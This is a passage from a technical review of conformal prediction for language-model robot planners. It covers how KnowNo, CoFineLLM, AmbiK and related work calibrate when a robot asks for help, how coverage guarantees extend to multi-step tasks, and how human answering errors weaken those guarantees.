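The direct remedy is to sample many chains of reasoning and count their conclusions, but this brings back coarse frequencies and multiplies the computing time. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies conformal methods to answers pooled from many complete chains and is, by its own account, the first to address the uncertainty of that pooling. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, for questions about images. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes other methods that calibrate when a model should stop thinking or when to reject what an agent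 has done. *Beyond Surface Statistics* takes its confidence scores from the model's internal activity, which outside users of a commercial model cannot see. None of this work comes from robotics, where a person may be waiting for the robot to move while the model generates the samples.

### Training the planner to need smaller sets

The methods above take the language model as it is. *CoFineLLM*, by Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, changes the model so that its scores produce smaller sets. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model on new examples so as to reduce a number called the loss. For a planner, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the confidence in the correct action. *CoFineLLM* adds a second term with weight λ:

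loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of [ψ × max(0, r − t)].

Here t is the conformal threshold and r is the highest confidence given to any wrong action. The factor ψ is 1 if the correct action reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not, though training replaces this jump with a smooth curve because the optimizer works from slopes. With a threshold of 0.30, if the correct action has confidence 0.55 and the strongest wrong action has 0.35, the set contains both and the extra term is 0.05. If the wrong action falls to 0.25, the term is zero, since the robot would now act without asking. If the correct action has only 0.20, the term is also zero and only cross-entropy works to raise its confidence, so the model learns to get the correct action into the set before it learns to keep wrong ones out.

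The threshold changes with the model, so the training procedure regularly recalculates it from a calibration set. Because the scenarios in that set then influence the model, if only through the threshold, a strict guarantee in deployment requires a new calibration set.

The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a simulated grid world. The robot receives orders such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" and chooses one of six actions at each step. The experiments used 4,000 scenarios for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. Before fine-tuning, the model gave high confidence to wrong actions throughout. At a target of 95 percent coverage, its sets contained all six actions at every step, so coverage was valid but the planner was no help in choosing an action. The robot always asked for help and, with a person answering, always succeeded.

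Most of the reduction came from ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy, which cut the help rate from 100 percent to 12.7 percent of steps and the average set size from 6 to 1.138. The conformal term reduced them further, to 9.7 percent and 1.109. The researchers then kept both fine-tuned models and changed the target, and also moved the models to an environment with different objects.

| Target coverage | Steps with a question: cross-entropy only | With the conformal term | Missions with no question: cross-entropy only | With the conformal term |
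|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| 95%, new environment | 11.7% | 6.0% | 58.9% | 71.7% |

The benefit shrinks abruptly between 95 and 96 percent, where the share of missions without a question is almost the same for both models. Users with the strictest requirements, who face the most questions, therefore gain the least. Coverage was also well above target, at 97 percent when the target was 85. By the rank argument, coverage should be close to 85 percent unless many scores are tied. One possible reason is that several sequences of moves can complete the same order, but calibration scores only one reference plan. Whatever the cause, the robot was probably still asking more questions than its user's allowance required.

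The new environment was a three-by-five grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and the threshold still came from the old environment. Coverage was 98.1 percent with the conformal term and 95.1 percent without it. The guarantee does not cover a change of environment, so these results are encouraging but apply only to the 80 scenarios tested, which used the same four kinds of task as before. The researchers also had a small wheeled robot with an arm carry out plans in a miniature street.

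*CoFineLLM* also tested ConfTr, an earlier loss that Stutz and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2022. Training with ConfTr never reduced the set size below six options or the help rate below 100 percent. ConfTr replaces the yes-or-no test of whether an option is in the set with a smooth curve, which goes flat when a confidence is near 0 or 1. If a model starts out wrong and very confident, the optimizer has no slope to follow. ConfTr might have done better starting from a model that cross-entropy had already improved, so the failure is better evidence about the starting point than about ConfTr's value for planners in general.

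### Clear and ambiguous commands in AmbiK

A robot that asks for help in half of all scenarios is useful if those are the ambiguous ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robots ask in the right scenarios, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear version tells the robot to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous version says only "a mug" when the kitchen also has a glass one. The ambiguous commands fall into three types, depending on whether the right choice is determined by the person's preference, common sense or safety. In 42 percent of pairs it is preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should ask. In the rest, a good robot should not need to ask.

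Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, LofreeCP and LAP, a variant of KnowNo that also accounts for whether the objects in an option are present and whether the action is possible and safe. With α set to 0.2, the help rates barely differed.

| Method and model | Help rate, clear commands | Help rate, preference commands |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% |
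| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% |

KnowNo with Llama-3-8B did no better than chance at deciding when to ask, and LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked slightly more often when the command was clear than when it was ambiguous. The results look better on a second measure, the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version received the larger set, which reached 44 percent for LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B. But this measure is hard to reconcile with the help rates. KnowNo with GPT-4 scored 16 percent on it, while the help rates imply that this robot never had more than one option in a set.

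The test itself may cause some of the failure. For preference commands, any suitable object counts as correct during calibration, so a set with only the glass mug passes. During evaluation, the set must contain the mug the person had in mind. A threshold calibrated on the lenient rule will be too high for the strict one, and the robot will ask too seldom. The help rate also counts an empty set as a decision not to ask, whereas KnowNo's original robot asks in that case. The benchmark used just 100 calibration examples, but that alone would typically shift coverage by only about four percentage points.

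These flaws do not explain why clear commands triggered as many questions as ambiguous ones. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to the models' probabilities, which they consider a poor guide to uncertainty. Their implementation of KnowNo did reproduce its high help rate on its original kitchen data, with 85 percent compared to the original 86. Those scenes hold three or four objects and call for one step, while an AmbiK kitchen holds about 23 objects and a plan averages more than seven steps. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may distinguish clear commands from ambiguous ones. Calibration cannot make this distinction because it applies one threshold to every command, so clear and ambiguous commands with the same scores receive the same prediction set.

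## The rule for asking, its guarantee and its first tests

Calibration gives the robot a set of options, but the robot can carry out only one. In KnowNo, by Ren and colleagues, the robot acts if the set contains exactly one option. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks from the set, supplies an unlisted action or halts the robot.

The robot can ask the person a question instead of showing a list of the options in the set. When a robot sorts food onto two plates and both plates are in the set, a simple rule can turn the set into the question "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For two other robots, one in a kitchen and one with two arms, a language model wrote the question from the set.

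### From coverage to task completion

Suppose that each scenario has exactly one correct option. If the set contains only that option, the robot carries it out and the task is done. If the set contains the correct option and others, the robot asks, the person picks the correct one, and the task is again done. The robot can fail only when the correct option is missing from the set. Therefore

P(task completed) ≥ P(correct option in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

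Ren and colleagues calibrate at a stricter internal level, so the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence for the calibration set they drew. The proof also requires that the person answer correctly whenever the robot asks and that the robot's arm succeed at the chosen action. Calibration cannot check either assumption.

The failures allowed by the user's chosen error rate, α, are not equally serious. If the prediction set contains only the metal bowl, the robot heats it, but if the set contains two wrong options, the person notices and halts the robot. Each counts as one failure, and α does not control how many are of each kind.

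An empty set also counts as a failure in the proof, since it cannot contain the correct option. With five options, the highest confidence is at least 0.2, so the set can be empty only if the threshold is above 0.2. For example, at a threshold of 0.30, the set is empty if the confidences are 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. The robot then asks for help, and a person who told it what to do would rescue the task, but the guarantee does not depend on that. The robot also has to ask when the set contains only "an option not listed here", because that option gives it nothing to carry out.

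### Orders that several actions would satisfy

If a person asks for a soda and has no preference, the Coke and the Sprite are both acceptable, so there is no single correct option to calibrate on. Ren and colleagues mark every acceptable option and calibrate on the one with the highest confidence. If the Coke has a confidence of 0.45 and the Sprite 0.35, the nonconformity score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

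The rank argument still holds because the engineers choose the score in the same way in every scenario. With probability at least 1 − α, the set for a new scenario contains the acceptable option that the planner rates highest. This is equivalent to containing at least one acceptable option. The set includes every option that reaches the threshold, so if it contains a lower-rated acceptable option, it also contains the highest-rated one.

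Marking only one arbitrarily chosen soda as correct would sometimes give a higher nonconformity score and could lower the threshold. Accepting both therefore tends to reduce the number of questions. In one kitchen scenario, the person said "Bring me something to drink", and the counter held a Red Bull, a Pepsi and a bottled tea. All three were acceptable and the set contained only the tea, so the robot did not need to ask. But the robot can still ask an unnecessary question, because the rule depends only on the number of options in the set. If both sodas reach the threshold, the robot asks which one to bring, even though the person would be happy with either.

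### Five simpler rules on a simulated table

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler rules, using Google's PaLM-2L as the language model.

- Simple Set adds options, from most to least likely, until their total confidence exceeds 1 − α.
- Ensemble Set does the same, but its scores are the frequencies with which the model chooses each option over 20 prompts with different worked examples.
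- Prompt Set has the model write out the prediction set itself.
- Binary has the model propose an action and then add the word "certain" or "uncertain".
- No Help always carries out the option with the highest score.

Simple Set treats the planner's confidences as accurate probabilities. With a target of 85 percent, it acts without asking only if the top option alone exceeds 0.85. Suppose the planner gives one drawer 0.80 and no other option more than 0.08. Simple Set adds a second option and asks, while KnowNo, with a calibrated threshold of 0.30, opens the drawer.

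The tests used the same simulated table of blocks and bowls as the comparison of letter scores with sentence scores. Software picked a goal at random, such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl, then made the instruction vague about an object's name (attribute ambiguity), a number (numeric) or a direction (spatial). Each rule had 200 trials for each type of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85 percent.

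KnowNo came closest to the target success rate overall, and the other rules missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. With 200 trials, chance alone can move a success rate by about five percentage points either way, so small differences mean little. Some differences were much larger, and Prompt Set succeeded in only 35 percent of the spatial trials.

The researchers also varied the failure allowance and compared how much help each rule needed to reach a given success rate. KnowNo needed less than Simple Set, and the gap was widest for the most ambiguous instructions, at up to 24 percent (apparently percentage points, since the paper describes a drop from 81 to 67 percent as 14 percent). Binary did well at some success rates, but users cannot choose the rate. Ensemble Set did well when the user tolerated many failures, but it took 20 times the computation, and more help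 could not fix the scenarios in which the correct option never came up.

Prompt Set and Binary might have done better with a model trained to state its uncertainty. Ren and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, then the most powerful model OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune, but its accuracy stayed very low and it overfitted even with thousands of examples.

### The kitchen robot

The main hardware test for single-step plans used a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. Each scenario had three objects on the counter and an instruction from one of seven equally likely types. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some were clear but indirect ("I want a healthy fruit to munch on"), and some had several acceptable answers. Others didn't specify a location, involved something unsafe, or required working out what "it" referred to. The allowed failure rate was again 15 percent.

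| Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help | 62% | 51% | n/a | 0% |

The guarantee applies to the first column. The second column is lower because the arm failed at about one action in seven, which violates the assumption about execution.

In simulation, Ren and colleagues had to give Simple Set a failure allowance of 24 percent to match KnowNo's success rate, so its nominal allowance is a poor guide to how often it fails. With success rates matched, the 14-point difference in help rate must come from how the two rules build their sets. The same pattern appears outside robotics. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, use a single confidence threshold like KnowNo's because scores based on cumulative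 confidence give larger sets, even after calibration. Those scores are meant instead to make coverage more even across situations.

KnowNo produced 25 more correct plans per 100 orders than a planner that never asks, and it asked 67 questions to do so. A planner that asked only when its top choice was wrong would have needed 25 questions for the same gain, so the other 42 were not needed to correct a wrong first choice. No real planner can be that selective when the instruction itself is ambiguous.

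The robot also skipped some questions it should have asked. In one scenario, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two sodas and two drawers. The prediction set contained only putting the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be what the person meant, and Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

Calibration does not necessarily remove such a bias. Instructions that leave the location open make up one seventh of the kitchen scenarios, and each typically has two equally likely goals. A robot that never asked about location would be wrong in about half of these, or 7 percent of all scenarios. That fits within a 15 percent error allowance if the robot makes few other mistakes. A user who often leaves the location open would see failures much more often than the overall rate suggests.

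The help rate also depends on the mix of instructions the researchers wrote. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that KnowNo did well partly because its test tasks were simple and uniform. Their rerun on 300 of the kitchen tasks had a success rate of 79 percent.

### Two arms, and newer models

Ren and colleagues also ran a test in which every instruction was ambiguous. Two robot arms stood at a table with a bin at each end, and neither arm could reach the far end. A person might say "Pick up the mango and pass it to me. I am next to the bin", without saying which bin, so the robot could not tell which arm to use. With a target of 85 percent, the robot's plans were correct 84 percent of the time and it asked for help 92 percent of the time. In ten trials on the physical robot, it succeeded nine times and asked nine times. The high help rate is appropriate because hardly any of these instructions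 could be settled without a question. The test therefore shows that the robot asks when it should, but it does not show that the robot can save the person trouble.

All these results date from 2023, and newer models have replaced PaLM-2L. The guarantee applies to any planner after recalibration, but the reported help rates do not carry over. Prompting rules such as Binary might work better with newer models, which would weaken the case for calibration.

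Recent evidence on that is mixed. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested small models from current families, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on written instructions to robots. Derner compared a direct prompt, which asked the model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", with a rule that estimates calibrated probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. This rule is a different method from conformal prediction. On household instructions, it had significantly lower costs than the direct prompt and two other uncalibrated baselines in all 18 comparisons, averaging 0.28 per instruction against 0.57 to 0.83. When Derner applied it unchanged to new kinds of robot, its advantage was significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons. The calibrated rule had also learned from 432 labelled instructions, while the prompts used none.

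A model's own decision to ask can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the possible answers. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had six open models diagnose why a simulated robot had failed, with the option of answering that the cause could not be determined. They tested the effect of moving this option from the end of the list to the beginning in six combinations of model and failure type. In three of them, the models' use of it fell from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent. KnowNo's shuffling keeps such a bias from consistently favouring one action.

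### When the person answers wrongly

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always helps faithfully when they report success rates for KnowNo's experiments, and they list this assumption as a limitation. People misread questions, change their minds and answer while doing something else. The language model can also write a question that blurs the difference between two options.

Suppose that the person gives the right answer to a fraction h of the robot's questions. (If the set has no correct option, the right answer is to halt the robot.) The task can then fail because the set misses the correct option, which happens with probability at most α, or because the robot asks and the person answers wrongly. Adding the two gives

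completion ≥ 1 − α − (help rate) × (1 − h).

For the kitchen robot, with α = 0.15, a help rate of 0.67 and h = 0.95, the floor is 0.85 − 0.67 × 0.05, or about 82 percent. By the same calculation for other tests, human error lowers the floor most when the robot asks for help most often.

| Test | Help rate | h = 1 | h = 0.95 | h = 0.90 | h = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, attribute ambiguity | 18% | 85% | 84% | 83% | 81% |
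| Kitchen | 67% | 85% | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Two arms | 92% | 85% | 80% | 76% | 67% |

*Lowest completion rate that the bound allows, at α = 0.15, if every action succeeds.*

An engineer who knows h can compensate by choosing a smaller α. The help rate will then rise, but it cannot exceed 1, so the completion rate is at least h − α. If h = 0.95, setting α to 0.10 guarantees at least 85 percent completion however often the robot asks, but if h = 0.80, this method cannot guarantee 85 percent at any α. A smaller α may also reduce h, because larger sets are harder to choose from.

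Asking several people would help if their mistakes were independent. If three people are each right 95 percent of the time, at least two of them are right more than 99 percent of the time. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) also assumes independence to derive a lower bound on accuracy for groups that choose from a conformal set. But a badly worded question may mislead all three in the same way, and the robot would interrupt three people instead of one.

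Better questions could raise h directly. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that hard-to-answer questions lead to wrong or uncertain replies, and then to more questions. Their robot chooses which visible attribute to ask about by weighing how well the attribute separates the candidate objects against how easily a person can answer.

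### How people choose from a conformal set

A prediction set contains no guidance on how to choose among its options. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe several strategies people might use and conclude that the connection between coverage and good decisions is unclear. Ding and colleagues consider two extremes. An expert who always recognises the correct answer when it is in the set has an accuracy equal to the coverage. Someone who picks at random does worse as the set grows, and is right half the time when a set contains the correct option and one other. KnowNo's proof assumes that the person choosing is an expert of the first kind.

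Experiments have found that when people do not already know the answer, their accuracy is well below the sets' coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial on recognising objects, judging the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. In the main experiment, 450 people received no help, a fixed list of three suggestions or a conformal set. The lists and the sets had about the same coverage, but people were more accurate with the sets than with the lists in all three tasks.

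In the emotion task, however, people were right only 59 percent of the time, even though the sets contained the correct answer about 92 percent of the time. So when the set contained the correct answer, people chose it at most about 64 percent of the time. The model's top suggestion was right 67 percent of the time, so letting a person choose lowered accuracy. In a follow-up with larger sets, averaging 2.77 options instead of 2.49, people's accuracy fell to 57 percent.

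Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people identifying objects in distorted photographs. Except on easy pictures, people made more mistakes when the prediction set was larger, even when it contained the correct answer. This supports the worry that a smaller α reduces h.

These participants judged pictures and comments from strangers. Someone who has asked a robot for a bowl knows which bowl she meant, so she should be much closer to Ding and colleagues' expert. The results apply more directly to a remote operator who supervises many robots and did not give the order, or to a user who must choose between technical steps she does not understand. None of these studies measured h for people answering a robot about their own requests.

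Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested whether people should be free to reject the set. In one version, participants had to choose from the set, and in the other, they could select "Other" and give any label. Accuracy was higher in the first version over the whole range of useful settings. In the second, participants gave the right label when the set lacked it less often than they gave a wrong label when the set contained the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that the second version works well only if people learn when to distrust the set.

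KnowNo lets its user supply an unlisted action or halt the robot instead of choosing a listed option. This design is better for someone who knows what she wants, and it may also be better for an uncertain supervisor. In the photograph task, forcing a guess did no harm because every wrong label was equally bad. But when all of a robot's options are wrong, making the person pick one can cause damage, while halting usually only causes a delay.

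### Setting the rule for a fallible person

Engineers can choose α by measuring how often people end up with the right answer, instead of fixing coverage and hoping that people answer well. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do this by testing different thresholds with real participants. They assume that a person who finds the correct answer in a large set would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it. One answer then provides information about many thresholds, so the search needs far fewer trials. However, they search for the threshold with the highest accuracy, and their method does not guarantee a rate the user specifies. In their experiment, it did better than an earlier method based on a mathematical model of how people choose.

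Another approach assigns a cost to each question. Pathak and Krishna simulate a person who, when a robot asks why it failed, gives the true cause 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful reply 15 percent of the time and a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. Trying a repair costs 1 unit, choosing the wrong repair costs another 10, and a question costs 3. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of 11 − 10p. Asking first has an expected cost of 6 − 1.5p, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. If the person were always right, asking would cost 4 and the robot should ask when p is below 0.70. The robot should therefore ask a less reliable person less often, whereas KnowNo's rule is the same for any person and any cost of interruption.

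When the models in this study asked, their diagnoses were right 70 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as the simulated person's. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked no less often when the cost of a question quadrupled. Pathak and Krishna recommend deciding whether to ask based on the model's measured accuracy and stated costs, not its confidence. Their rule minimizes average cost, so unlike KnowNo it does not let a user set a maximum failure rate.

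A person can also answer clearly but wrongly insist on an instruction. Derner scripts replies to a robot's request for clarification, and the reply for an unsafe instruction is "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The robot treats the reply as new evidence and decides again whether to execute the instruction or refuse. KnowNo's robot does whatever the person picks, without making a second decision.

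## Keeping the guarantee over a plan of several steps

The asking rule guarantees a success rate for a single decision, but most household jobs take several. To heat food, for example, the robot has to open the microwave, put the right bowl in and close the door. The planner chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A user who allows a 10 percent failure rate usually means the share of jobs that fail, rather than the share of actions.

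### Why calibrating single steps fails

The rank argument holds only if the cases are interchangeable. It therefore fails for the simplest extension, which pools the steps of all the calibration tasks, treats each step as a separate scenario and computes one threshold from them. Steps from the same task share a room, an instruction and a history, so they are not independent. As Ren and colleagues point out, the robot's actions also influence the situations it faces later. If it puts the metal bowl in the microwave at the second step, the third step starts from a scene that would never arise in a correctly executed task, and the context of every later step changes too.

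If coverage were exactly 90 percent at each step, a robot could complete anywhere from none to 90 percent of its ten-step tasks, depending on how the misses were distributed. It would complete 90 percent if the misses all fell in the same tenth of the tasks, and none if every task had one miss.

Lin and colleagues give a smaller example in which one coin toss decides whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes half its tasks. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it completes none. In both cases, a confidence of 0.5 is accurate for each step, but multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, which is the wrong success rate for the whole task.

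### One score for the whole task

Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one data point. Engineers collect N tasks and label the correct option at each step, with each context as it would look after the correct earlier actions. The nonconformity score of a task comes from its worst step:

score = 1 − (lowest confidence given to the correct option at any step).

Each task now gives one number. The tasks are independent draws even though the steps within a task are not, so the rank argument applies to tasks as it did to single decisions. The engineers compute the quantile and threshold as before and apply the same threshold at every step. Labelling 400 multi-step examples takes about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

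Suppose that the planner gives the correct options in the microwave job confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest is 0.6, so as a calibration task the job would have a score of 0.4. If the robot meets the same job in deployment, the outcome depends on the threshold. (At the second step the metal bowl has a confidence of 0.35, and no other wrong option exceeds 0.2 at any step.)

| Threshold | Open the door | Put the bowl in | Close the door | Outcome |
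|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | correct option only | both bowls | correct option only | completed with one question |
| 0.5 | correct option only | plastic bowl only | correct option only | completed without a question |
| 0.7 | correct option only | empty set | correct option only | counts as a failure |

There is a gap to close between calibration and deployment. Calibration scores a task with all its steps in view, whereas the robot sees one context at a time and has to build each prediction set before it knows what comes next. Write λ for the threshold, fₜ(y) for the confidence in option y at step t, and Cₜ for the set of options that reach λ at that step. For any plan y₁, …, y_T,

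min over t of fₜ(yₜ) ≥ λ ⇔ fₜ(yₜ) ≥ λ at every t ⇔ yₜ is in Cₜ at every t.

The smallest of several numbers reaches the threshold exactly when all of them do. Choosing one option from each step's set therefore produces the same plans that would pass if the whole sequence were evaluated at once. At a threshold of 0.3, there are two such plans, one for each bowl.

This equivalence is the reason for using the minimum. If the plan's score were the product of the three confidences, 0.432, the robot could not determine at the first step whether opening the door belongs to a plan that passes, because that would depend on confidences it has not yet computed.

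Scoring a plan by its lowest step confidence undermines one of Ren and colleagues' claims, that the sets are as small as possible on average if the planner's confidences are true probabilities. The claim relies on a theorem by Sadinle and colleagues that ranks answers by their true probability, and the lowest step confidence is not the probability of the plan. A plan with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 is twice as likely as one with 0.6 at all three steps, yet both score 0.6. Using the minimum does not affect coverage. Later systems that reused the same kind of score include HERACLEs (a planner for temporal-logic missions), S-ATLAS (a planner for robot teams) and ConformalNL2LTL (a translator).

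### From covered steps to a completed task

Suppose that the robot has acted correctly up to some step. Three things can happen next.

- The set contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct option among others. The robot asks, and the person picks the correct one.
- The set lacks the correct option, and the task may fail.

After either of the first two, the robot has again acted correctly, so its next context is the one that a correct history produces. It therefore stays on the correct history until a set omits the correct option for the first time. Calibration limits the probability that this ever happens in a task to α, which gives

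P(task completed) ≥ P(correct option in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

Engineers need no calibration data from tasks that have gone wrong, because a task already counts as a failure in the proof once the robot makes a mistake. After that mistake, the robot faces contexts unlike any in the calibration set, where coverage is unknown, but any recovery only raises the completion rate. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the robot does after its first mistake.

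The assumptions about the arm and the person now have to hold at every step. The person may answer any question wrongly, so the guaranteed completion rate falls by the probability of a wrong answer times the average number of questions per task.

### Dividing the failure allowance among the steps

An older approach gives each step its own share of α. By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. For a ten-step task with α = 0.1, a 1 percent miss rate at each step therefore keeps the probability of any miss at or below 10 percent. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to plan around moving agents whose future positions have to be predicted.

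The drawback of the union bound is that it needs more data. With a 1 percent allowance for each step, it needs at least 99 calibration tasks before the threshold excludes anything, while the sequence method needs 9. The stronger guarantee, which holds with 99 percent confidence for the calibration set actually drawn, raises the sequence method's minimum to 44 tasks. The union bound then needs 688, if the engineers also divide the remaining 1 percent chance that the guarantee fails among the ten steps.

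Ren and colleagues call the union bound too conservative, but how conservative it is depends on whether misses cluster in the same tasks. If misses at different steps were independent, each step could fail 1.05 percent of the time, so an allowance of 1 percent would be only slightly too strict. The bound is more conservative when misses cluster, as they would if a cluttered room or an odd instruction made several steps hard at once. Lin and colleagues found this kind of clustering in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, the chance of getting through the first several steps was higher than the product of the success rates at each step.

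*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compared the union bound with a single score for the whole trajectory when predicting the paths of pedestrians and an F-16 aircraft. The single score gave tighter regions in both cases, and it helped more with the pedestrians, whose prediction errors included more extreme values. The union bound divides α among the steps, which pushes each threshold far into the tail of the errors, so the regions become large when the tail is long.

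### Longer tasks and lower thresholds

The sequence method still has some difficulty with long tasks. Its score depends on the step where the planner gives the correct option the lowest confidence, and a longer task has more steps where that confidence could be low.

In an invented example, the probability that the correct option's confidence falls below c is c² at each step, independently of the other steps. The correct option's confidence then reaches the threshold λ at all T steps with probability (1 − λ²)^T. For 90 percent coverage, λ is 0.32 for one step, 0.19 for three, 0.10 for ten and 0.06 for thirty. A wrong option with a confidence of 0.15 is therefore left out of the set in a three-step task but included in a ten-step one. Longer tasks have more steps, and the robot asks for help at a larger share of them. If the planner's confidence in the correct option instead varied between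 tasks but not between the steps of a task, the threshold would stay at 0.32 for any number of steps.

The help rate per step can understate how many missions need human help. In the *CoFineLLM* experiments, with a 95 percent target, the model with ordinary fine-tuning asked for help at about one step in eight, but it asked at least once in most missions.

*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrated much longer tasks, in which a robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a chair. A search could last 200 steps. The threshold from 500 calibration searches was only 0.06, even though the user's allowance was a generous 30 percent. The length of the searches is probably not the only reason the threshold was so low, since each score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the view and one for the action.

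With such a low threshold, a robot that asked for help whenever its set held several options would hardly ever move. CPNav's robot never asks. It takes the highest-scoring action in the set that it has not yet tried, and turns back when the set is empty. A low threshold therefore makes it travel farther but doesn't interrupt anyone. The guarantee assumes that the robot has enough steps to try every retained action. In 200 simulated searches, it found the object 86 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the same robot without calibration. Both rates are well above the 70 percent target, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of dropping unpromising directions than for the guarantee.

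### Sorting food onto two plates

Ren and colleagues tested the sequence method on a robot arm that sorted toy food. In each trial, the arm had to move three items from a table, putting those the person liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green one. The simulated person mostly liked healthy food, with exceptions such as a taste for peanut butter and a dislike of peaches. The prompt revealed her opinion of 10 of the 28 toys. The target success rate was 75 percent. They ran 50 trials with KnowNo and 50 with Simple Set, which adds options until their total confidence is high enough.

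| Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | 41% | 38% | n/a | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came within one percentage point of its target on both measures of success, though chance alone can move a rate over 50 trials by about 12 points either way. Simple Set matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans only because the researchers had raised Simple Set's nominal failure allowance to 42 percent. With the allowance at 25 percent, Simple Set asked for help at 87 percent of steps.

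KnowNo's robot needed help in 92 percent of trials, so it could rarely work alone. Frequent requests were hard to avoid in this task because the prompt left out the person's opinion of 18 of the 28 toys, or 64 percent, and about 96 percent of random trials would include at least one of those 18. KnowNo's help rates are slightly below both figures, which is consistent with a robot that mostly asks when it has not been told the answer, although the published rates do not show which items prompted the questions.

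If each item takes one step, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per trial. A person who answered 95 percent of them correctly would lower the guaranteed completion rate from 75 to about 66 percent.

### When several plans would do

The food can go onto the plates in any order, so a trial has several correct plans. The acceptable options at each step also depend on what the robot did earlier, since it cannot move the egg twice. Ren and colleagues represent the acceptable plans as a tree that branches wherever there is a choice. At each branch, they follow the acceptable option with the highest planner confidence. They then calibrate on the step with the lowest confidence along the resulting path.

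The proof then holds only if the robot follows the corresponding path in deployment. When the set contains several acceptable options, the person has to pick the one the planner ranks highest, even if she likes another just as much.

Suppose a robot has to put a blue and a yellow block in a bowl, in either order, and its prediction set keeps options that score at least 0.3. At the start, the planner gives the blue block 0.5 and the yellow one 0.4, so the robot asks which to move first. If the person picks blue, the planner gives the yellow block 0.7 at the next step and the robot finishes. If she picks yellow, the planner tends to treat the task as done and gives the blue block only 0.2, so the correct option drops out of the set. The task can then fail even though her answer was sensible, and this is a failure not included in α.

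Ren and colleagues suggest listing the options in order of confidence and asking the person to choose the first acceptable one. Someone who doesn't care which block goes first could easily comply, but someone with a mild preference has no obvious reason to suppress it. The ranking is also lost when the robot turns its set of options into a spoken question. The experiments assume faithful help, so they do not show how often real users would depart from the ranking or how much it would matter. The harm should be small when the planner is about equally confident along every branch. A more robust interface could let the person mark every acceptable option and have the software carry out the highest-ranked one, though the person would have to give a longer answer.

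Yuan and colleagues change the score instead. They use the lowest confidence over all acceptable options at every step, so that the prediction set contains all of these options with the chosen probability. If an instruction doesn't specify which of two holes a block should go in, both holes count as acceptable and the robot should offer both. This keeps the robot from guessing an unstated wish, but it also lowers the confidence threshold and leads the robot to ask questions even when the person has no preference.

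Even with this score, the coverage guarantee holds at later steps only if users choose among acceptable actions in the same way as whoever produced the calibration data. Those data follow only one acceptable action at each step, and the choice of action affects the contexts that come later.

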